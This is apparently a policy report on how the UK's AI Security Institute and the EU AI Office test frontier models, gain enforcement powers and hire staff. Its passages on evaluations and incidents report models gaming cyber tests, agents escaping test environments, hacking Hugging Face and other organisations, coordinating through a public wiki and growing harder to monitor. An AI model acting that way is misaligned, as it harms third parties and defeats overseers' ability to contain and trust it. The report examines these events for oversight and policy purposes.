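AI safety institutes ask developers for access to their models. An institute and a developer sign a voluntary agreement, and before a launch the developer lets the institute's staff use a nearly finished version of the model. The staff run tests they have prepared, study what the model did, and tell the developer what they found. The developer may then fix some of the problems. It also decides whether and when to release the model, because the institute has no power to approve or block the release. When the British government set up its AI Safety Institute (AISI), it said that the institute was not a regulator.

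Developers have reasons to agree to testing. They get free work from specialists, some of whom have access to government knowledge about weapons and hacking that a company could not easily get. They may also hope that cooperation will make binding laws seem less urgent.

A willing developer can give an institute more access than its customers get. In November 2026, OpenAI let AISI run cyber tests on a version of GPT-6.2 Astra, a new model, with its cyber safeguards switched off. Safeguards make a model refuse dangerous requests, so tests with them on can understate what it is able to do. Testing without them shows what an attacker might achieve after bypassing them or stealing the model, but it is a poor guide to what an ordinary user could do.

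The institutes can have little time to test a model before its launch. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI tested a version of the model from 10 to 13 November, about a week before OpenAI launched it. In those four days, the institute ran 12 attempts at its hardest cyber test. Half of them took more than 15 hours, so it must have run several at once. The test had taken five months to build, so the institute had to start work on it before the model arrived.

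Developers may also keep changing a model after the institute has tested it. In November 2025, AISI described tests on an early snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Such tests give a good idea of the final model but may miss late changes, and an institute without legal powers cannot insist on testing the final version.

The public usually learns the results after the launch. The two institutes published their first joint report, on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, four weeks after the model's release. Their second, on OpenAI's o1, came about two weeks after release, as did AISI's report on GPT-6.2 Astra. The developers could have acted on the findings earlier, but the reports came too late for customers and members of parliament to use them to argue against a release.

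### When developers kept their models back

AISI's access to unreleased models was incomplete at first. In April 2024, two months after AISI reported that it had begun testing such models, Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not yet shared their newest models with it before release. Both reports can be true, since AISI needed only one willing developer to begin. But Sunak had announced the promises of early access ten months before the Politico report, and AISI had no power to enforce them.

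Access improved as AISI became better known, and DSIT's report for the year to March 2026 recorded agreements with the major frontier developers. In September 2026, however, Anthropic did not give AISI its new model, Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) said this was the first time AISI had been excluded from pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that some people in Britain feared only the US government would review frontier models in future.

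The reason became clearer two weeks later, when *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) described a Politico report that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior official said the government wanted to secure American systems first, and justified the policy by saying "they're American companies". Anthropic said it was working with the government to widen access as quickly as possible. Both companies had launched further models on 22 September. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) counted Anthropic's launch as the second time in a month that the company had declined to submit a model to AISI.

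The White House described this as a request, and the American testing centre had no power to compel developers. But the companies had reason to take it seriously, because other parts of the government had a great deal of influence over them. Earlier in 2026, the government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to a Bloomberg report that Stan also described. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

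On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had changed its mind and would let developers share models with AISI before release. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) noted that neither the administration nor the two companies had confirmed this. AISI's work on GPT-6.2 Astra a month later suggests that the Telegraph's report was right, at least about OpenAI.

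AISI lost its early access to some of the most important new models for about a month because of a decision Britain had no say in. A British law requiring tests might not have prevented this, because Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to a group of American organisations, and a law that applied to models on sale in Britain would not have covered it. A testing law would give AISI more leverage over products that companies want to sell in Britain, but they could respond by launching there later or not at all.

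### How good did the British tests become?

AISI's cyber tests are the best public evidence of its technical ability. In these tests, a model tries to break into a simulated computer network called a *cyber range*. In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an attack on one of these ranges from start to finish. The range simulated a small company network with weak defences.

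AISI then built harder ranges, with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency. The hardest, called Zero Energy, had stronger security and no deliberate way in. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both OpenAI models had broken into it in every completed attempt, without human help. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

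The test separated the models clearly enough that AISI could tell the government that the ability to break into a better-defended network had appeared between one generation of models and the next. A specialist company and the country's own cyber defenders had checked the test's design. The results also supported OpenAI's decision to give both models its highest cyber risk rating, "Critical". Running its own tests made AISI much more useful than if it could only have repeated a developer's figures.

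But the test soon became too easy. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," de Zoete wrote. After five months of work, the first models to solve Zero Energy did so every time, so AISI can now use it to compare later models only by speed or cost. It needs a harder range to measure further improvement in their ability to break in. AISI has to keep replacing its tests to measure the newest models, whereas the EPA could use its 1971 air standards for years.

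The results may overstate or understate what the models can do. Nobody was defending the simulated network while the models attacked it, and a setup mistake gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. In July 2026 AISI had reported finding *cheating* in all of its cyber evaluations, meaning that models sometimes reached the goal in a way the test was not meant to allow, which can make them look more capable than they are. AISI also found that its results changed when it let models use more computing power, so a test with a low limit might understate what a determined attacker could get from the same model.

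AISI disclosed in an incident report that, during a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, AI agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations. It later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an unauthorised attack. On 1 October it described changes to the security of its tests and the work that remained.

Three years after its founding, AISI had skilled staff and demanding tests but was still improving the systems that contained those tests. A hurried start is hard to blame, because models had become far more capable since then and a slower institute would have met the same problem. AISI's decision to publish the incident probably helped its credibility, and a private company might have kept quiet about such an incident for longer. But a body that would one day inspect developers' security would need to show that its own security was sound.

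### Were they fast, or did they skip the slow part?

The institutes arguably moved quickly. AISI was testing unreleased models within nine months, even though it had to compete with some of the world's richest companies for researchers and, unlike the EPA and the NRC, did not inherit a trained workforce.

The institutes also avoided most of the steps that delay a new regulator. They could open without a legislature passing a bill, and they did not have to write regulations, consult the public on them, or create a procedure for developers to contest fines. The CFPB could not use most of its new powers without a director. CAISI had no legal powers to lose, and it signed agreements with three developers in May 2026, a month after the government fired its director.

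This explains much of the difference in speed, but the institutes still faced delays because they had to negotiate for access that a regulator could have demanded. The American institute took ten months to sign its first agreements, and in Britain some developers were slow to keep their promises. Negotiating was still quicker than passing a law. The Labour Party promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models in 2024 and won the general election that July, but more than two years later developers' cooperation with AISI was still voluntary.

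Both institutes have reached the first two of the six dates used for the other agencies, founding and opening. Neither has reached the third, usable powers, so neither can carry out a compulsory act or impose a penalty. The EU AI Office is the better test of how long those steps take for AI because its powers come from a law.

Testing a model and penalising its developer also require different standards of evidence. AISI could publish the Zero Energy results with a note about the mistake in the setup so that readers could allow for it. If it had fined OpenAI based on the same test, the company's lawyers would have challenged that mistake first, then asked whether the model had cheated, whether the tested version matched the one on sale, and why AISI had chosen those limits on computing power. An enforcement body would need written rules on all of these points before its first case, and would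 have to give the developer a chance to reply.

If Parliament gave AISI legal powers, it would become something like an inherited agency, with more than 100 technical staff and several years of test results. It would already have the staff who are hardest for a new regulator to hire. AISI might lose some of its access at first, because developers share information more freely with a body that cannot use it against them. Its staff would also bring habits from years of testing models with the developers' permission, and some of them used to work for those companies. The NRC's engineers similarly brought both useful knowledge and an assumption about large pipes from the Atomic Energy Commission.

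## How long did it take before the EU AI Office could compel an AI developer?

The EU AI Office sent its first binding requests for information on 24 August 2026. That was 31 months after the European Commission decided to create the office, but only three weeks after the office's powers came into force. Britain's AISI was testing unreleased models nine months after ministers announced its forerunner, but it needed developers' permission. Most of the AI Office's longer wait came from the timetable in the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence.

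The AI Office is part of the digital department of the European Commission, the EU's executive body. Any fine the office prepares is therefore legally a decision of the Commission.

| Date | Event | Months since the founding decision |
|---|---|---|
| 24 January 2024 | The Commission decides to create the AI Office | 0 |
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force | 6 |
| 2 August 2025 | Developers of general-purpose AI models must start meeting their duties | 18 |
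| 2 August 2026 | The office may demand information, test models, require changes and impose fines | 30 |
| 24 August 2026 | The office sends its first formal requests | 31 |

The Commission founded the office before the AI Act became law, but after negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states had agreed on the Act in December 2023. A strong central office was a key part of that deal, according to *Getting serious about AI rules* (2024) by Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament who worked on the Act.

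The first request came just under 25 months after the AI Act entered into force. Canada's foreign-influence registry took about as long, but it had missed its estimated date, whereas the AI Act had always set August 2026 as the start of enforcement. The CFPB could examine banks after only a year because it inherited laws and examiners. The EU had no earlier rules for general-purpose models, so the AI Office had to explain the new duties before it could check whether developers met them.

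### A year of duties without enforcement

The models behind ChatGPT are examples of what the Act calls *general-purpose AI models*, which can perform many different tasks and be built into many products. Since August 2025 the Act has required developers of these models to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the material used in training. The Act treats the most advanced models as posing *systemic risks*, meaning risks of large-scale harm, so their developers must also assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents without undue delay. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists biological and nuclear incidents, cyber attacks and loss of control among these risks.

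For the first twelve months, the office could question developers but could not make them answer. It relied mainly on a voluntary Code of Practice, which it had drawn up with developers and researchers to show companies how to meet their duties. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Meta did not sign, and Elon Musk's company signed only the chapter on safety and security.

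The code was voluntary, but the powers due in 2026 gave companies a reason to sign it. Christoph (2026) explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the Commission had promised to trust signatories more and had told other developers to expect more requests for information. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office was very cooperative before August 2026. Mätzler is a lawyer who represents model developers, and so saw this first-hand but from the industry's side.

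The Commission also planned for a panel of independent scientists to spot dangerous models during the gap and send the office "qualified alerts", which are formal warnings about a model (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*). But the Commission did not announce the panel's 60 members until 1 June 2026 (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). The panel could therefore have helped for at most two of the gap's twelve months.

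Despite the extra year, many developers had published only a sketchy summary of their training data or none by August 2026, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The office may not have been ready to enforce the whole Act a year earlier, since Voss counted only about 30 people working on it in December 2024. But 30 people could have sent formal requests, which would have given companies that ignored the office's informal questions a reason to answer sooner.

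### What the office can now do

The Act lets the office begin with questions and move on to stronger steps:

1. *Demand information* (Article 91). A developer must hand over technical documentation, details of its training data and other records that the office asks for.
2. *Evaluate a model* (Article 92). If the documents are not enough, or the scientific panel sends a qualified alert, the office can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. The developer must provide access, including to the source code if the office asks for it.
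3. *Require measures* (Article 93). The office can require a developer to meet its duties or reduce a serious risk. In extreme cases it can restrict a model's availability in the EU or make the developer withdraw or recall it.
4. *Impose a fine* (Article 101). The maximum is 3 percent of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The two limits on fines are equal for a company with a turnover of €500 million. A smaller developer could face a fine of up to €15 million, however low its sales. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts the maximum at more than €9 billion.

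The Commission can fine a company without going through the first three steps. It can also fine a developer for giving false or incomplete answers, or for refusing access to a model. Article 101 sets the same maximum fines for these offences as for other breaches, although Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1 percent of turnover or €7.5 million. According to Euractiv, a company that does not reply gets a second request and risks a fine if it ignores that one too.

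The office may hold a "structured dialogue" with a developer before it evaluates a model or requires measures. If the developer offers commitments that would deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter. EU competition law has a similar procedure. Accepting commitments would probably be quicker than imposing a contested fine, but it would not establish whether the developer had broken the law.

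### What did the office send in August 2026?

The office sent its first requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv in an interview published on 26 August that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week, which fits Mätzler's date. The Commission confirmed the requests at a press briefing on 1 September, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026).

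The requests covered two subjects. One was safety and security, and Virkkunen said those questions went to some developers of the most advanced models. The Commission asked how they stopped people, or an AI, from stealing a model, how much access they gave outside testers, what they did with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitored a model's use after release.

The other set, on copyright and training data, went to more than 30 companies. Virkkunen said the Commission had chosen companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered its informal questions about copyright. Later reports often give "more than 30" as the total for both sets. That total is probably close, since Mätzler describes the questions on systemic risk as additions to a common request, but the Commission has not published a list of the companies.

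The office called the document a "Simple request for information". The companies had a legal duty to answer it, so it counts as the office's first compulsory act, even though a company that ignored it would get a second request before a fine. Three weeks is quick, even though the office had more than two years to prepare. It could move fast partly because it already knew from informal contacts which companies had not cooperated.

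### AI agents that broke into other organisations

The first serious test of the Commission's new powers began before they took effect. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent running on two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. On 31 July Anthropic said that its models had hacked three other organisations during tests (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*). The Commission could not demand an explanation from either company until 2 August.

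The EU's first response to the Hugging Face attack was mild. Senior officials said that developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026). A European association of small technology companies accused Europe of "silence" about the attack. Brando Benifei, who had led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company's blog post. OpenAI notified the EU under the Act, according to Euractiv, but it is unclear whether it did so before the post appeared.

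In September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Researchers then described an attack that OpenAI agents had made in May on RubyGems, a public software library. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that OpenAI sent the Commission an incident report about the wiki. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, would not say when the report arrived. The date matters because the Act requires prompt reports of serious incidents, and OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about the wiki for weeks before the company confirmed it in public.

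On 11 September Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could, in extreme cases, withdraw or recall a model. He did not say whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received a formal request.

OpenAI and Anthropic had given the office documents voluntarily, but the office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Virkkunen said in an interview that the recipients included both companies and several Chinese firms, which she did not name; Inside IT covered the interview on 12 October in *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic were probably not among the companies that received requests in August. Virkkunen said at the time that the Commission was leaving out some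 developers with which it was already in close contact, and *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) dates the requests to the two companies to October.

The European Commission reports that on 9 October it also called a special meeting of its scientific panel to discuss models escaping human control. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions in November. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and security. It also asked about reports that the newest models were becoming harder to monitor.

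By 6 December the Commission had not fined either company or opened formal proceedings against it. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing proceedings, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

### Does the AI Act cover a model that escapes during a test?

The Commission may have trouble penalizing the companies for these incidents. The AI Act exempts research, and both companies say their models escaped during testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats the cases as a test of whether the law applies to such escapes, and several lawyers doubt that it does. Bloomberg's unnamed sources gave the opposing argument that an escape could show the developer had failed to assess risks properly during its internal research.

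If the lawyers are right, the Commission could still question developers about the models they sell, but it could not punish them for some of the most dangerous things their models do before release. The sources' argument would close much of that gap. It also fits the purpose of the systemic risk rules, since a developer that cannot contain a model in its own tests has probably misjudged what the model can do. But a court would have to accept that a duty to assess risks applies to work the Act otherwise does not regulate.

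The timing could cause a second difficulty, because the companies' duties already applied in July 2026 but the Commission could not yet fine them for breaches. A company could argue that it should not be fined for something it did before the Commission could impose fines. The Commission could avoid this argument by focusing on what the companies did after 2 August, such as how quickly they reported later incidents and whether they answered its questions fully.

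The EPA's early cases were simpler because the 1899 law against dumping refuse plainly covered what many factories were doing. The AI Office has newer and much more detailed powers, but no court has yet ruled on what they cover.

### From 85 staff to 145

The office had around 85 staff in December 2024, of whom only about 30 worked on the AI Act. The European Commission's web page *European AI Office* gives a figure of more than 125. The page mentions events of May 2026, but the figure may be older. According to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament in June 2026 that the total had passed 140, including more than 40 people in the AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. In July, a Commission official told Soares that the office had 145 staff, with 38 in the safety unit and 34 in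 the unit for regulation and compliance. Either a few people had left the safety unit since June or the Commission counted them differently.

The two units that do most of the work on the Act together had 72 people, about half of the office. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigns for strict enforcement, said only about 35 people worked on enforcement. Each unit had roughly that many people, so Touzet may have been counting just one of them.

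Most of the other staff help European companies and public bodies develop and use AI, in areas such as robotics and health. The office therefore promotes the technology it regulates, as the US Atomic Energy Commission did. The office's first requests give no sign that promoting AI has made it lenient. Deciding whether to restrict a model that European businesses depend on would test its independence much more severely, but it has not yet had to do so.

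Soares reported on 30 July 2026 that the Commission had only proposed 38 more posts for the office, and that they depended on the EU's budget for 2027. McNeil wrote a day later that the EU was expanding the office with 38 people who would begin monitoring AI companies. Soares's account is more specific and almost certainly right. The EU's budget year starts in January, so the office could not have used that money to fill the posts by early December. The safety unit already had 38 members, which may have added to the confusion.

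### Is the office large enough?

The Commission says publicly that enforcement has begun and is working. Regnier told journalists in September that the Act was "fully enforced" and no longer just rules on paper. Virkkunen said the Commission was ready to take every step needed to make companies comply, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026).

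The office also has outside help. It can call on the scientific panel and has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser. By September, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The office has opened confidential channels for people who work with AI companies to report violations, for companies that build products on other developers' models, and for members of the public with complaints.

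Critics think the office is far too small. In December 2024 Voss wanted more than 200 people in the compliance and safety units by the end of 2025. Seven months after that date, the units had 72. Christoph reports that Pour Demain, a think tank, recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Even if all 38 proposed posts went to the two units, they would have 110 people, still short of Pour Demain's target.

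Voss justified the figure of 200 by arguing that the office needed experts on every systemic risk, on the market and on the law, and by pointing out that Britain's institute, AISI, already had more than 150 people and no law to enforce. He did not base the figure on an estimate of the workload. By 2026, AISI had more than 100 technical staff, while the AI Office's whole safety unit had about 40 people, not all of them technical.

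The critics' case is stronger when they say what the extra staff would do. In November 2026 Pour Demain and other groups, supported by two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, published an open letter to EU leaders. The groups pointed out that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves. They wanted the EU to be able to check those declarations, for example by verifying how much computing power a developer had used and whether its test results were correct. Uuk reports that they also called on the Commission to use its full range of powers, including fining developers and removing models from the market.

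The office could not lawfully send its first request before August 2026, so more staff would not have brought it forward. The staff shortage will matter more when the office tries to evaluate a model itself. AISI spent five months building a single cyber test, and the AI Office also has to cover biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control. It can hire outside experts for some of this, but it needs enough specialists of its own to choose the tests and defend the results against a developer's lawyers. The TSA had a similar problem in 2002 supervising the contractors it used for hiring.

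The office's job has also grown beyond models. Since August 2026 it has enforced the Act's transparency rules and bans on harmful practices for products whose maker also developed the underlying model, such as ChatGPT. It does the same for AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. Different people may handle chatbot complaints and investigate escaped agents, but both tasks draw on the same limited staff.

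### Most member states were late as well

National authorities enforce the transparency rules and the bans for most other AI products. They will also enforce most of the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, which the EU has postponed to December 2027 and August 2028. Each member state had until 2 August 2025 to tell the Commission which body would be its single point of contact. By March 2026 only eight of the 27 had done so, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). Some of the other 19 may have chosen their authorities without formally notifying the Commission, and some may have notified it since.

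These delays do not affect the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, because only the Commission supervises developers of general-purpose models. They matter more for companies that build chatbots on another developer's model. These companies have had to follow the transparency rules since August 2026, but there may be nobody checking that they do in countries that have not set up their authorities.

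## Why is technical hiring slow, and what shortens it?

The US government takes an average of 87 days to hire someone. The EU's main route to a permanent post took 13 months when auditors measured it in 2020. After applications closed, the AI Office took almost 20 months to fill its top scientific job. Low pay is part of the reason hiring is slow, but governments also lose time on approvals, general exams, nationality rules and vetting. Most of the faster methods bring in people on short contracts, or people who used to work for the companies the agency regulates.

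### Where the time goes

A government hire usually goes through six steps. Someone approves the post and its budget, the agency advertises it, and officials assess the applicants. The agency then runs background or security checks and negotiates pay and a start date. The recruit then serves a notice period, perhaps moves to another city, and starts. Most official figures for hiring time cover several of these steps, so two agencies' averages often cover different ones.

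US federal agencies take an average of 87 days to hire someone, according to Starr in *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*. Starr is chief information officer of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy. The average is down from 101 days in the 2024 financial year, a figure reported by the government technology news site MeriTalk, but it still misses OPM's 2025 target of under 80 days. FEDmanager's *Dashboard Gives Insight into Federal Government Hiring Timelines* reported that the average rose by four days between 2021 and 2023, while OPM was trying to cut it.

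| What the figure covers | Duration |
|---|---|
| US government: from the request to hire to an accepted offer | 55 days |
| US government: from an accepted offer to the first day at work | 46 days |
| CFPB in 2011: from the closing date to a list of qualified applicants | 11 days |
| CFPB in 2011: from the list to a choice | 22 days |
| CFPB in 2011: from the choice to an offer | 6 days |
| EU entrance competitions, 2020 audit | 13 months |

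The first two figures come from the Federation of American Scientists' *Hiring Process Map Permitting Workforce* (2024) and add up to the old average of 101 days. Almost half of that time came after the candidate had accepted an offer. To reach 80 days without shortening that period, agencies would have had to cut the time before acceptance from 55 days to 34.

*Developing our human capital* (2011), a report to Congress by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), gives a total hiring time of 39 days. The bureau was proud that this beat the 45 days in OPM's model, but the count ran only from the close of applications to the offer. It left out the time spent approving the post, advertising it and waiting for the recruit to arrive. New examiners then had two to four weeks of training.

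In the EU, most permanent officials enter through competitions run by the European Personnel Selection Office (EPSO). Candidates who pass go on a reserve list, from which any EU institution can recruit. The European Court of Auditors' *The European Personnel Selection Office* (2020) found that this worked well enough for generalists but less well for specialists. According to The Brussels Times' *EU should recruit more staff outside the Brussels bubble*, competitions took 13 months on average, three months longer than EPSO's goal, and institutions then needed more time to pick people from the list. Specialists also risked failing the general reasoning tests before being assessed in their field.

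EPSO has since simplified its tests, but there is little sign yet that the results come faster. Batista Cabanas and Heinz (2026) reported in *EPSO exam* that its general exam for graduates returned in 2026 after a gap of seven years. They expected more than 50,000 candidates, with about 3 percent reaching the list. After an unprecedented number of people applied, EPSO said testing would start in the autumn. Candidates can also ask for a review of their results, and replies usually take two to six months, according to EPSO's *Begäran om omprövning*.

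A competition for AI and cybersecurity experts was due to take applications from 8 September to 13 October 2026, according to EPSO's *Open competitions for permanent staff*. If it opened on time and takes 13 months, the list of successful candidates will be ready in about October 2027, more than a year after the AI Office gained the power to fine developers.

American agencies have nearly the opposite problem with assessment. The Federation of American Scientists found that for 90 percent of openly advertised federal jobs, agencies assessed applicants using only a self-rating questionnaire and a personnel officer's reading of their CVs. This is quick, but a personnel officer may not be able to tell whether an applicant who claims to be a good machine learning engineer is one. If nobody on the resulting list can do the job, the manager has to start again.

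### Why specialists say no, or can't say yes

The AI Office advertised salaries of about $55,000 to $120,000, according to Transformer's 2025 article *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. EU staff pay little tax, so the offer is better than it looks. But technical staff at the top AI companies can easily earn more than $1 million a year, at least eight times the top of the AI Office's range. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, said the salaries would be good in almost any other sector.

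Some specialists accept lower government salaries. The Commission recruited 27 technology specialists for the EU AI Office in two rounds in 2024, and the office's safety unit attracted people from Google, Oxford University and Britain's AISI. Probably no government can match a frontier developer's pay, so an agency has to look for people who care enough about the work to take a large pay cut. There may be enough of them to fill a unit of 40, but an agency that depends on them must avoid losing many to hiring delays.

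The AI Office's hiring took several months, and Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a group that works to reduce risks from AI, told Transformer that potential recruits had taken other jobs while they waited. Nobody seems to have counted them. The best candidates are likely to have the most other offers, so slow hiring may reduce both the number and the quality of the candidates who remain.

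The Commission normally employs only EU citizens, which rules out many candidates before they apply. Siddhi Pal of Interface, a European think tank, said the pool of Europeans with the right skills was very small. Many had moved to the United States for higher pay. Others preferred cities with a large AI industry, such as London or Paris, and the AI Office's jobs are in Brussels. Higher salaries might persuade some people to move there, but they wouldn't make Indian or American researchers eligible.

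Pressure to balance the EU's 27 nationalities narrows the choice further. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, doubted that any formal rule required this balance and thought it was more likely an unspoken political wish. Transformer reported that the pressure had slowed the office's hiring, but gave no example of a candidate who missed out on a job because of it.

Security checks lengthen the wait after a candidate accepts. The 46 days in the American figures include vetting, notice periods and house moves, but they are an average over all federal jobs, many of which need only basic checks, so the wait for someone who needs a high-level clearance is probably longer. The TSA dealt with slow checks by letting thousands of airport screeners start before it had finished vetting them. An AI regulator would take a bigger risk by doing the same, since its testers may handle unreleased models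 and the methods for breaking their safeguards.

### The search for a lead scientific adviser

The AI Office's longest vacancy, for lead scientific adviser, involved most of these obstacles. The adviser was to guide scientific work on general-purpose models, especially testing. When the office opened on 29 May 2024, it had filled every senior post except this one and the head of the AI safety unit. The Commission expected to announce both appointments no earlier than that summer, according to Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission's AI Office* (2024).

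The Commission looked first among people who already worked for EU institutions. When the office was just over 100 days old, Petropoulos and Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, argued in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* that the Commission was highly unlikely to find a qualified AI scientist inside those institutions. They pointed out that Britain's institute had taken under three months to hire people with more than 50 years of combined experience at frontier developers. They also warned that without a respected scientist in charge, the office would struggle to attract other scientists.

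On 25 October 2024, Bertuzzi (2024) reported in *EU search for AI Office's lead scientific adviser* that the Commission's internal search had found nobody suitable for the adviser post and that it would consider outsiders. The post had also been caught up in internal politics.

The European Commission's *Lead Scientific Adviser for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) then invited applications from 15 November to 13 December. The post was temporary and senior, with basic pay of about €13,500 to €15,000 a month, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The AI Office is hiring a Lead Scientific Advisor for AI* (2024). Candidates had to be EU citizens with at least 15 years of professional experience. Nobody had worked for that long on models like ChatGPT, which was released in 2022. The requirement favoured professors and senior managers over the younger researchers who had built the newest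 systems.

Dozens of people applied. Kroet (2025), in *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI*, reported that the Commission was still choosing five months after the deadline. The Commission said it would prefer a European, which is odd if citizenship was already required. EU institutions can make exceptions, which may explain the statement. In 2023 the Commission had used one to appoint Fiona Scott Morton, an American, as its chief competition economist, a post with a say in fines on large technology companies. President Macron of France and others objected to the choice of a non-European, and Scott Morton withdrew. After that, few officials would have wanted to propose another American for a job that involved judging American companies.

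The EU AI Office had no adviser when the duties on developers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. The post was still empty in December 2025, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*, although the safety unit had found a head after 18 months, an official with two decades of experience in digital policy. By 3 August 2026, the day after the office's enforcement powers took effect, the European Commission had announced that Alessandro Abate would be the adviser.

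| Stage | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| From the office's opening to the public advert | 29 May to 15 November 2024 | 5½ months |
| Applications open | 15 November to 13 December 2024 | 4 weeks |
| From the closing date to the announcement | 13 December 2024 to about 1 August 2026 | Almost 20 months |

At the CFPB's average speed, the Commission would have made an offer on 21 January 2025. A senior post deserves a more careful search than a typical one, but not obviously one that takes 18 months longer. Pay doesn't explain the delay well, because dozens of people had applied knowing roughly what the job paid. The Commission gave no reason in its announcement, but the best candidates may have dropped out or asked for terms it couldn't offer, or officials may have disagreed about whom to choose.

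Abate is a professor of verification and control, according to the University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*. His field develops ways to check that systems with partly random behaviour, such as autonomous vehicles, do what they should. The Commission appointed a respected academic from outside its staff, roughly what Petropoulos and Reddel had wanted two years earlier.

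It is hard to tell how much the vacancy hurt the office's work. It did not delay the first formal requests for information, which the office sent as soon as it reasonably could. The voluntary Code of Practice missed its deadline of 2 May 2025, but an official told Kroet this was because participants had asked for more time to comment. If the vacancy did any harm, it was most likely to the office's own model tests, which take months to build and which the adviser was meant to shape.

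### Paying more and skipping steps

Congress required the CFPB to offer pay and benefits comparable to those of the Federal Reserve Board, so the bureau could compete for bank examiners and lawyers who would have turned down ordinary government pay. The bureau first had to grade its jobs and set up its own payroll, so it could not use the new pay system until February 2011, seven months after the law passed. When it opened that July, it had almost 500 employees. Only about 200 people from the older agencies had accepted offers by then, so the bureau had recruited most of the rest itself.

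The bureau did this without *direct-hire authority*, which lets a US agency appoint a qualified applicant without ranking everyone who applied. It relied on temporary permission to hire outside the normal competition until its own system was ready. It also paid a Treasury service centre to post its job adverts and rate applicants, and got permission to bring back retired federal employees for key jobs on better terms than usual. Negotiating that last permission took from January to May 2011.

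Direct hiring saves time on assessment, at the risk of missing a better candidate or appointing someone's friend. Managers also have to know they can use it. In fiscal year 2024, 26 percent of federal hiring managers did not know about the hiring flexibilities open to them, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

Britain's institute exceeded normal civil service pay by adding an allowance. In one advert, the AI Safety Institute, as AISI was then called, offered £105,000 to £135,000 (roughly $140,000 to $180,000), made up of a basic package of £54,710 and an allowance. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, told Transformer that the government had deliberately freed it from much of the usual bureaucracy. AISI also says it can employ people of nearly all nationalities in many technical roles, which gives it a far larger pool of candidates than the AI Office has. At least two of the AI Office's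 staff moved to AISI in 2025.

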